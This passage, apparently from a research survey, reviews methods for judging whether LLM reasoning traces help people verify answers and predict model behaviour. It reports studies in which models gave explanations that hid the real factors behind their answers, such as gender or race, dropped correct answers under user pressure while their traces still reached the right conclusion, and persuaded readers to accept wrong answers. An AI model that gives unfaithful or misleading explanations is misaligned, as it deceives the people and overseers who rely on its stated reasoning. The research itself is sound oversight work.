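The type of explanation that helped most depended on whether participants thought they could solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the raw trace. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, they did best with arguments on both sides, judging 64.0% correctly.

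Participants correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right in 55.8% of cases when they said a raw trace had helped them understand the AI, and in 66.7% when they said it had not. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. Participants who found a trace unhelpful may have noticed real faults in the reasoning, or hard problems may have produced both confusing traces and wrong answers.

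### A score that doesn't reward blind acceptance

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a single number for how well explanations support verification. A reader first judges the answer alone. This sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that the reader accepted (false positives, FP);
- wrong answers that the reader rejected (true negatives, TN);
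- right answers that the reader rejected (false negatives, FN);
- right answers that the reader accepted (true positives, TP).

A reader then judges each answer again with the explanation. For each group, v is the share of these second judgments that are correct. The balanced verifiability score is their plain average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A reader who ignores the explanations and keeps every first judgment also scores (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Readers score higher only if the explanations lead them to correct some wrong first judgments without abandoning too many right ones.

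Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small language models as readers. To check that this was reasonable, they had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The models agreed with the students moderately well, provided the models could reason before judging an answer shown without an explanation. The models did not get this extra reasoning when they saw an explanation, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

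Zhu and colleagues' main finding is that more accurate models do not write explanations that are easier to verify. They followed two small models through post-training, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. They describe v_bal as largely stagnant over this training. However, both models ended with a higher v_bal than they started with on all four benchmarks. For example, the score for Tulu3.1-8B rose from 0.737 to 0.839 on grade-school maths problems.

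The improvement came mostly from readers confirming right answers more often. Of the wrong answers that readers had rejected on their own, the share they still rejected after reading the explanation fell in all eight comparisons. Preference training may be partly responsible. Tulu's v_FP on the maths problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602 during that training, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had removed clues to the errors.

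Larger models did worse on wrong answers. On the same maths problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time but had a v_bal of 0.569, compared with 0.804 for the much weaker Llama3.1-8B. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong and readers had rejected its answer, its explanation persuaded them to accept it about three quarters of the time. One of the exceptions to the trend is Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on competition maths and had the highest v_bal there.

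I am cautious about concluding that stronger models write more deceptive traces. Stronger models make few mistakes, so these scores are based on few cases, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot no matter who explains them. The readers were also small models judging the work of larger ones.

Better presentation did not reliably help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language, and all three versions lowered v_bal on the grade-school problems. They also found that hedging only the answers the model was least confident about worked no better than hedging all of them, because the model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was wrong.

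Two methods did help, and both added information. For maths, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out disagreements. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and a smaller model added notes about the errors and the claims that could not be verified. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

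### Finding the faulty step

A reader may correctly reject an answer without knowing what is wrong with the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in solutions to test whether 50 participants could find them. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems for which all six solutions were right. They then planted a single wrong calculation or premise in some of the solutions to nine of these problems.

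Each participant worked through three problems and saw all six formats for each. They looked for errors in one problem, rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in another, and answered questions about the structure of the reasoning in the third. They then chose a favourite format.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
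|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Winner of a vote among several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |

Participants liked the plan followed by a solution best, but they missed over 40% of the errors planted in it. They still said they would rely on it more than on any other format except the plain chain. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation. They found most of the errors in that format, but also raised more false alarms than with any other.

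The study is too small to rank the formats reliably. The favourite beat the plain chain of thought by 13 votes to 11, and each false-alarm rate is based on a few dozen judgments at most. Participants also saw the same problem in six versions, so they could have spotted a wrong number by comparing versions. Even so, the gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is large, and it would not have shown up in the votes for a favourite.

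*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing each of its 800 participants a single trace. The trace discussed an image and a short description of a social situation, and concluded that what happened was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some traces had no errors, while others had a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

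| Trace | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but fewer than half of the missing premises. This is probably because a contradiction is visible on the page, while readers have to work out that a premise is missing. Some participants may also have thought the missing premise too obvious to state. Models had the same difficulty. When Park and colleagues asked a model judge specifically about missing premises, it caught 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the clean traces.

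Missing premises were also the most common fault in unaltered traces. GPT-5.2 flagged them in roughly 56% to 68% of the traces from six models. Readers are probably even less likely to notice that a trace has left out a cue, since the argument can be complete without it.

Trust correlated much more strongly with whether people agreed with the verdict (0.82) than with the quality of the reasoning. On flawed traces, people who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean traces, while people who reported an error gave 1.99. Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown whether people stopped checking once they liked the verdict or whether finding an error lowered their agreement.

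A confident tone, with words like "definitely" and "clearly", also reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but hardly changed agreement or trust. These averages seem to include traces without errors, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms.

### Useful to a reader, or true of the model?

These experiments measured whether the text was useful to a reader, not whether the model had used the reasoning in it. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as a reason why the answer is correct, which need not be the reason the model gave that answer. Lim and colleagues also do not treat traces as faithful records of a model's computation.

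We can learn little about faithfulness by asking people how well a text helps them understand how an AI reached its answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants found a one-sided argument more helpful for this than the raw trace, even though DeepSeek V3 had written the argument after R1 had answered. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, the text that participants rated best for understanding the model's conclusion came from a program that followed fixed rules. Participants couldn't check where the answers came from, so they presumably rated how clear the explanations were.

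Faithfulness still matters for verification, because it affects what a reader should conclude from a mistake. Suppose a trace says that the square root of 169 is 14, but the model has memorized the triangle's perimeter and answers 30 anyway. A careful reader would find the mistake and reject the answer, even though it is correct. If the model had relied on the trace, the mistake would have been a good reason to reject the answer.

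Right answers with bad reasoning can be common. Kawabata and Sugawara found that 59% of Llama-2 7B's solutions to yes-or-no questions had the right answer, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. This is partly because a model can get half of such questions right by guessing.

Bhambri and colleagues produced the same mismatch on purpose by training small models on right answers paired with either correct or incorrect traces. On the questions about overlapping periods, Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer 63.9% of the time after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. Correct traces gave better results on some other datasets, so incorrect traces are not generally better for training. But for a model trained this way, a mistake in the trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

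An explanation can also become more useful without becoming more faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted words. The arguments against an answer and the fact-checker's notes came from other models, and may have helped readers because they contained objections that played no part in how the first model reached its answer.

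## Can a reader recover the model's answer from the explanation alone?

In verification, the reader sees the model's answer and decides whether it is right. In forward simulation, the experimenter hides the answer and the reader has to work out what it was. If readers succeed only when they have the explanation, the explanation must contain some information about the model's answer.

### How the test works

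The experimenter records the model's explanation and answer, removes the answer, and gives a simulator one of three things:

- **The question only.** This measures how predictable the answer is without any explanation.
- **The explanation only.** This measures whether the text determines the answer by itself.
- **Both.** The explanation's raw gain is the simulator's accuracy here minus its accuracy with the question only.

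*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used this design with people, who predicted an AI's classification in each of 20 test trials. The researchers withheld the classification so that participants could not copy it. They regard being able to predict an AI's decisions as a minimal requirement that does not guarantee people will work well with the AI.

The simulator has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the model writes that the square root of 169 is 14 and gives the triangle's perimeter as 31 cm. A simulator who predicts 31 cm succeeds. If the experimenter scored predictions against the correct answer, 30 cm, a simulator who ignored the trace and solved the problem would be marked right, and one who followed the trace would be marked wrong.

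In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a similar objection to scoring explanations by how closely their wording matches explanations written by people. If the right answer is A and the model chose B, an explanation that argues for A scores higher than one that argues for B, even though it doesn't support the model's answer.

### Why wrong answers are the most informative

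A strong simulator that sees the question may solve it instead of relying on the explanation. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the simulator can solve all 100. The simulator will predict those 90 answers without reading the explanations, so the explanations can add at most ten correct predictions, all on questions the model got wrong. Following the explanation and solving the problem lead to the same prediction when the model is right, but usually to different ones when it is wrong.

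*Evaluating Explainable AI* balanced its items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label. A question-only baseline is still necessary because some mistakes are so natural that the simulator makes them too. In the paper's forward test, people correctly predicted 69.7% of the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. Five kinds of explanation changed this by −2.6 to +5.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

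More capable simulators can be worse at predicting a model's wrong answers because they correct the mistakes in its reasoning. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a maths problem and a simulated student's faulty solution without its final answer, and told them to continue the solution and preserve every mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained for the task, reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time.

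### When the explanation gives the answer away

The opposite problem is label leakage, where the simulator can copy the answer from the explanation. Deleting the model's final answer does not prevent this if the last line of the trace is "5 + 12 + 13 = 30".

*Evaluating Explainable AI* avoided leakage by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. This works less well for a chain of thought, which is about one particular question. Researchers can instead change the question, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does, but the test then becomes counterfactual simulation.

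Leakage can also be subtle. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) studies a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Explanations of the form "A is a B" usually go with the "follows" label and "A is not a B" with the "contradicts" label, so a simulator can guess the label from the grammar.

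Hase and colleagues estimated that even human explanations usually leak the answer, about 85% of them in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs like the ones above. They don't think leaking makes an explanation bad, but they wanted to stop it from dominating the score.

Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) uses three measurements for each item i:

- a_i is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
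- b_i is 1 if it does so from the question alone, and 0 otherwise.
- k_i is 1 if it does so from the explanation alone, and 0 otherwise.

The effect of the explanation on one item is a_i − b_i, which removes the credit for answers the simulator could predict anyway. To deal with leakage, Hase and colleagues sort the items by k_i, average the effect within each group, and give the two groups equal weight:

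LAS₁ = average of (a_i − b_i) over items with k_i = 1

LAS₀ = average of (a_i − b_i) over items with k_i = 0

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| | Items | Predicted from the question | Predicted from the question and explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80 (100%) | +40 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 11 (55%) | 10 (50%) | −5 |
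| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 90 (90%) | +31 |

The raw gain is 31 points, and the LAS is (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5. The explanations made predictions slightly worse when they didn't give the answer away, which the raw gain doesn't show.

Leakage can still raise the score after this adjustment. In this example, the leaking items contribute +20 to the score and the others −2.5, so LAS can be positive even when explanations help only by leaking. Equal weighting also makes the score more sensitive to each item in the smaller group. Changing one prediction among the 20 non-leaking items moves the LAS by 2.5 points, compared with about 0.6 for one among the 80 leaking items. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

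### What the adjusted scores showed

Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the simulator. On the sentence pairs, T5 predicted 93.7% of the answers when given one kind of explanation, but those explanations had an LAS of −15.8. The ones that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on the sentence pairs and 14.7 on the commonsense questions.

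The setup most like a chain of thought, in which one model wrote an explanation and another used it to answer, scored 0.6 and 3.8. A setup that generated a separate explanation for each possible answer before choosing one scored higher, at 6.7 and 10.3. An explanation written to support a given answer may therefore be more helpful for predicting the model's answer than one written before any answer is chosen.

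To check T5 against people, three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 items. Their leakage judgments correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the item scores correlated only weakly (0.29). T5 classed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could predict the answer from 87 of them. This is a serious weakness, since the non-leaking group determines half of the LAS. Sia and colleagues object more generally that the same explanation of the same model could get a different score with a different simulator.

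Crowdworkers also rated the explanations. Leakage was a better predictor of their ratings than whether the explanation helped the simulator, so people may like an explanation partly because it makes the answer obvious.

### Leakage or sufficiency?

Hase and colleagues treat being able to predict the model's answer from the explanation alone as a sign of leakage, but other researchers treat much the same result as a merit. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examines explanations made up of words selected from the input. Such an explanation is sufficient if the model makes nearly the same prediction from those words as from the whole input, and the paper's definitions require a faithful explanation to be sufficient. Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of thought, with sufficiency defined as a low H(A | C).

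Both readings can be reasonable. Without seeing the question, a reader can get 30 from either "The perimeter is 30 cm" or "The legs are 5 and 12, so the hypotenuse is 13, and the perimeter is the sum of the three sides". The first explanation states the answer and the second gives enough reasoning to derive it, but k_i is 1 for both.

This makes LAS a poor fit for mathematical traces. Almost any derivation complete enough to follow would count as leaking, and half of the score would depend on the few that were incomplete or confusing. Calling the result sufficiency doesn't solve the problem, because "The perimeter is 30 cm" is sufficient too. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) finds that sufficiency is hard to interpret and, by itself, captures only relative information.

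### Measuring what the explanation adds

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much an explanation adds to a restatement of the question and answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

They train two evaluation models. One predicts the answer y from the restatement b, and the other predicts it from b together with the explanation r. The score is

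REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

Suppose the first evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.5. If the explanation raises this to 0.8, REV is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. An explanation that only repeats the restatement should leave the probability at 0.5 and score 0. One that lowers it to 0.25, because it supports some other answer, scores −0.69. REV therefore measures how much an explanation helps, while the item scores in LAS can only be −1, 0 or 1.

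Chen and colleagues applied REV to chains of thought that the older models GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote for commonsense questions. The average scores were similar (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. Scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. The chains of thought mostly supported whatever answer came next, which is what forward simulation requires, but that support is little evidence that the answer was right.

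REV has trouble when the restatement itself reveals the answer, because the explanation then has little left to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to make the evaluator ignore leaked answers instead. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A small model is likely to use shortcuts, so these words are probably leaks.
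2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, while the rest of the explanation mostly stays the same.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on words that help in some versions but not others.

The RORA score is the average of log p(y | x, r) from this evaluator minus log p(y | x) from one that sees only the question x.

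Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The useful explanation listed relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. A good score should rate this explanation about equally with or without "The answer is True" at the end, and well above explanations that contain no facts.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Raw accuracy gain |
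|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Restated question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

(The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Only RORA passed. LAS scored the restatement above the facts, and REV scored the bare answer highest. On multiple-choice questions, however, REV also ranked the explanations sensibly. RORA's scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of individual explanations (0.36), while REV's barely correlated with them (0.05).

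Jiang and colleagues scored explanations against the dataset's correct answers. To use RORA for forward simulation, an experimenter would have to score them against the model's answers instead. RORA and REV also don't measure whether an explanation is factually correct, and a high score on either doesn't show that the model used the explanation.

### Giving the trace to another model

A simpler approach is to delete the answer from the trace and see what answer the remaining text leads to. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used one model to remove explicit statements of the answer from traces, then inserted each edited trace into other models as though those models had written it. On problems that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%.

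Some of this agreement was on the same wrong answer, which is harder to attribute to the models solving the problem independently. Traces from a much weaker model also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, from 45% with an empty trace to 24%.

Pal and colleagues asked the receiving models to solve the problem, not to predict another model's answer. A trace could raise agreement just by supplying the right medical formula. Even after the stated answer is removed, the remaining calculations may fully determine it.

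### Traces that lead to a different answer

Sometimes a reader follows the trace correctly but fails to predict the model's answer, because the answer does not follow from the trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 traces that accompanied wrong answers in a task that involved counting. In 434 of them (62%), the number the model returned could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described counting but contained none, some stopped early, some contradicted the answer, and some confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. For some providers the visible text was a summary, so the missing work may have been in the hidden trace.

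A trace can contain a lot of reasoning and still conflict with the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model rated how well traces covered the reasoning behind the final output. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored over 99%, although the rater noted that some contradicted part of the final answer. The score was not meant to penalize such contradictions.

Researchers have found similar mismatches in models that answer questions about images and videos. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) used a judge to check whether each response's trace and answer were consistent, and found that contradictions became more common after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) also found that models trained only for right answers often reached them with reasoning that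 didn't match them. It suggests that writing the trace helped these models attend to relevant parts of the image, even parts the trace never mentioned. If so, the trace could contribute to the answer without explaining it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced mismatches by asking a model a question and then challenging it eight times without new evidence, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. A judge read only the trace, not the question or the correct answer, and reported which option the trace arrived at, if any.

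In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found and correctly chose C. After being asked "Are you sure?" once, it worked through the question again in its trace and concluded C, but then answered D.

When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right to a wrong answer under pressure, its trace still concluded the right answer 50.7% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on a harder multiple-choice set. The figure was 32% on grade-school maths, where the answer is usually the last number in the reasoning, but there were only 25 such switches. GPT-4o checked 100 of the mismatches between trace and answer, and found the same conclusion in 86 traces, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1.

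With Qwen3-32B's thinking mode turned off, the share fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel causes the gap. But their other figures suggest that thinking mainly prevented failures in which the reasoning also went wrong, so mismatches made up a larger share of the remaining failures. On the general-knowledge questions, the model abandoned a right answer in 12.0% of cases with thinking and 30.1% without. Mismatches therefore occurred in about 6% of cases with thinking and 4% without, while changes without a correct trace occurred in about 6% with thinking and 26% without.

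Li and colleagues also found that, just after the trace, the model assigned the highest probability to the right answer letter in 84% of the mismatches, even though it went on to give a different answer. They suspect that a wrong letter suggested by the user often interfered at this late stage. Rewriting the answer to match the trace did not fix the problem. On the general-knowledge questions, it did harm in 56% of the cases where it was applied and corrected the answer in 13%, because the traces also mentioned the wrong option the user had suggested.

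### How much comes from the last line?

Even when the trace and answer agree, a reader may need only the trace's conclusion. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026), models wrote a trace about a set of paragraphs and then answered a question using both. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy with only the last line of the trace was within 2.0 points of accuracy with the full trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

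The reader here was the model that wrote the trace, and it was scored on accuracy rather than agreement with its original answer. Still, the result suggests that in forward simulation, a simulator given the whole trace might get nearly all its information from the conclusion. Hiding only the final answer therefore does not test whether the earlier reasoning is informative.

How a model receives a trace also affects whether it follows the trace's conclusion. Li, Shi and Li had models write a trace from one version of a passage, then replaced the passage with a version that supported a different answer. gpt-oss-20b followed the new passage in 24.0% of cases when the old trace was in its own thinking, and in 78.0% when it received the same trace and passage in a new request, partly because the new request put the passage after the trace. In cases without a conflict, the trace improved accuracy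 by 4.7 points in both setups. A reader who predicted the answer from the trace's conclusion would thus do well in the first setup and badly in the second, even though the text was the same.

### A convincing explanation may not lead to the answer

Ikram and colleagues also used forward simulation to check explanations of students' mistakes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a maths problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write the reasoning of a seventh-grade student who had made one plausible mistake. A model judge rated how realistic each explanation was, with instructions to give the lowest score to any in which the student solved the problem correctly and then forced the wrong answer. In one such explanation, the student correctly found that a package contained 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to get the required answer of 4. To test where each explanation led, they removed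 its final answer and had their specially trained Llama model continue the reasoning.

The judge gave 67.3% of the 26,584 traces the highest score for realism, but only 42.9% led the Llama model to the intended wrong answer. The Llama model's own limitations probably caused some of the failures, since it had recovered only 70.2% of the answers in the earlier test. The researchers suggest that a trace can also fail because its faulty step is too subtle or comes too early to influence the continuation.

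Claude wrote these traces to explain an error it had been given, so they are not a model's account of its own reasoning. The 42.9% therefore doesn't measure how often chains of thought are faithful. It does show that a judge's impression of an explanation is a poor substitute for checking which answer the explanation leads to.

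## Does the explanation help predict the model's answers to other questions?

In forward simulation, the explanation may already contain the answer the simulator has to predict. Leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for this afterwards, while counterfactual simulation changes the question, so copying the old answer helps little. If a trace calculates the perimeter of a right triangle as "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", a simulator who copies the 30 will be wrong about a right triangle with legs of 6 cm and 8 cm, but one who infers from the trace that the model applies Pythagoras' theorem can predict that it will probably answer 24.

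The test also reflects a common reason for wanting an explanation. Someone who has read why a model rejected one job applicant may want to predict its decision on the next.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to run this test on explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

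For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write several related questions. People then read the original question, answer and explanation, and decided whether these implied an answer to each new question. They had to follow the explanation even where it was wrong. If a model claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, they had to predict that it would answer yes for pigs. The researchers dropped the questions for which the explanation implied nothing, and calculated two scores from the rest:

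- **Precision** is the share of these questions on which the model gives the answer that people inferred.
- **Generality** is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It is high if the explanation has implications for many different questions.

Suppose an explanation implies answers to six of ten new questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of them. The explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the average similarity between the six questions is 0.3, its generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality.

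On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Neither chains of thought nor post-hoc explanations were clearly more precise, although Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be, since the model writes them before it answers. As a check, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score does depend on the explanation's content.

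An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found it (about 0.01 to 0.02). The people rating plausibility agreed with one another at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to win human approval might not make their explanations more precise. They suggested rewarding a model for explanations that help simulators predict the model's answers, an idea that Counterfactual Simulation Training later took up.

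Their study has no baseline. Nobody predicted the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't reveal how much the explanations contributed.

### The hummingbird and the dollar bill

Some changed questions require facts that the explanation doesn't give. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an example of the kind of question to write, which starts from whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The explanation says no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram, but the explanation doesn't mention that weight.

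The explanation contains nothing about dollar bills. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that the question mainly tests whether the simulator and the model have the same beliefs about the world. A model that believed a dollar bill weighs 2 grams would answer no, consistent with its stated reasoning, but the test would count the explanation as imprecise.

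As in forward simulation, a simulator may predict the model's answers correctly without the explanation, here by knowing what peas and dollar bills weigh. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation and not their own knowledge.

Chen and colleagues had recognized part of this problem. They told people to fill gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model treated as true for each new question would take too long.

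### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues' own test adds the missing baseline and chooses the changed questions differently. They also wanted a test that would keep working on newer models. In a post about the paper, they argue that planted cues now mislead leading models much less often, so the cue test has little left to measure. They report that Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

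Their test has four steps:

1. Give the model a description, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results. Record its answer (heart disease or not) and its explanation.
2. Choose a second description that differs from the first in one or two features.
3. Show a simulator both descriptions and the model's answer to the first, and have it predict the model's answer to the second. Then repeat this with the explanation included.
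4. Run the model on the second description and check both predictions.

Let A₀ be the simulators' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. The raw gain is A₁ − A₀. Because a simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, Mayne and colleagues divide the raw gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

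NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For GPT-5.2, simulators were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The raw gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 9.55/27.50 = 34.7%. On net, the explanations removed about a third of the simulators' mistakes. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect predictions with explanations, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

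Dividing by the possible gain can change how models rank. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised prediction accuracy by 8.06 points, and those from Gemini 3 Flash raised it by 7.81. But Flash was easier to predict without explanations (74.63% against 71.62% for Pro), which left less room for improvement, so its NSG is higher (30.8% against 28.4%).

The second descriptions are existing entries in the same dataset rather than edited copies of the first, which avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Real entries can also differ in two features at once, which tests whether an explanation conveys how the features combine.

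The study drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing, employees leaving a company, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The employee dataset is synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

### What the explanations added

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on the 7,000 pairs, using five models as simulators, four of them from the same 18. Explanations helped the simulators predict every model's answers. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, NSG showed no clear trend with size. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%.

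NSG varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from six of the smaller models reliably made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on the moral dilemmas.

No explanation could have brought NSG to 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find each one's most common answer to every changed question. A simulator that always predicted this answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' actual scores were about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the gap between those scores and 100%.

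### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with about 6% to 9% for the larger models they list. The definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

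In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against taking active measures that cause direct harm.

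The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Both models chose to swerve. Neither had mentioned gender in its first explanation, and the reason each gave for continuing applied just as well to the second dilemma.

The simplest interpretation is that both models favoured sparing the women. The example doesn't quite prove this, because the main experiment recorded only one answer to each question, and either model might have answered differently on another run. Still, a reader who relied on the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction about both models.

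In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her occupation. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something important, but we can't tell which of the two it was because both changed.

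Despite such cases, the income data as a whole don't support the idea that models mainly conceal the influence of sensitive characteristics. Highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer data, a change in radiation therapy raised the rate of such explanations by 83%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use task-relevant features.

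### Would another model's explanation work as well?

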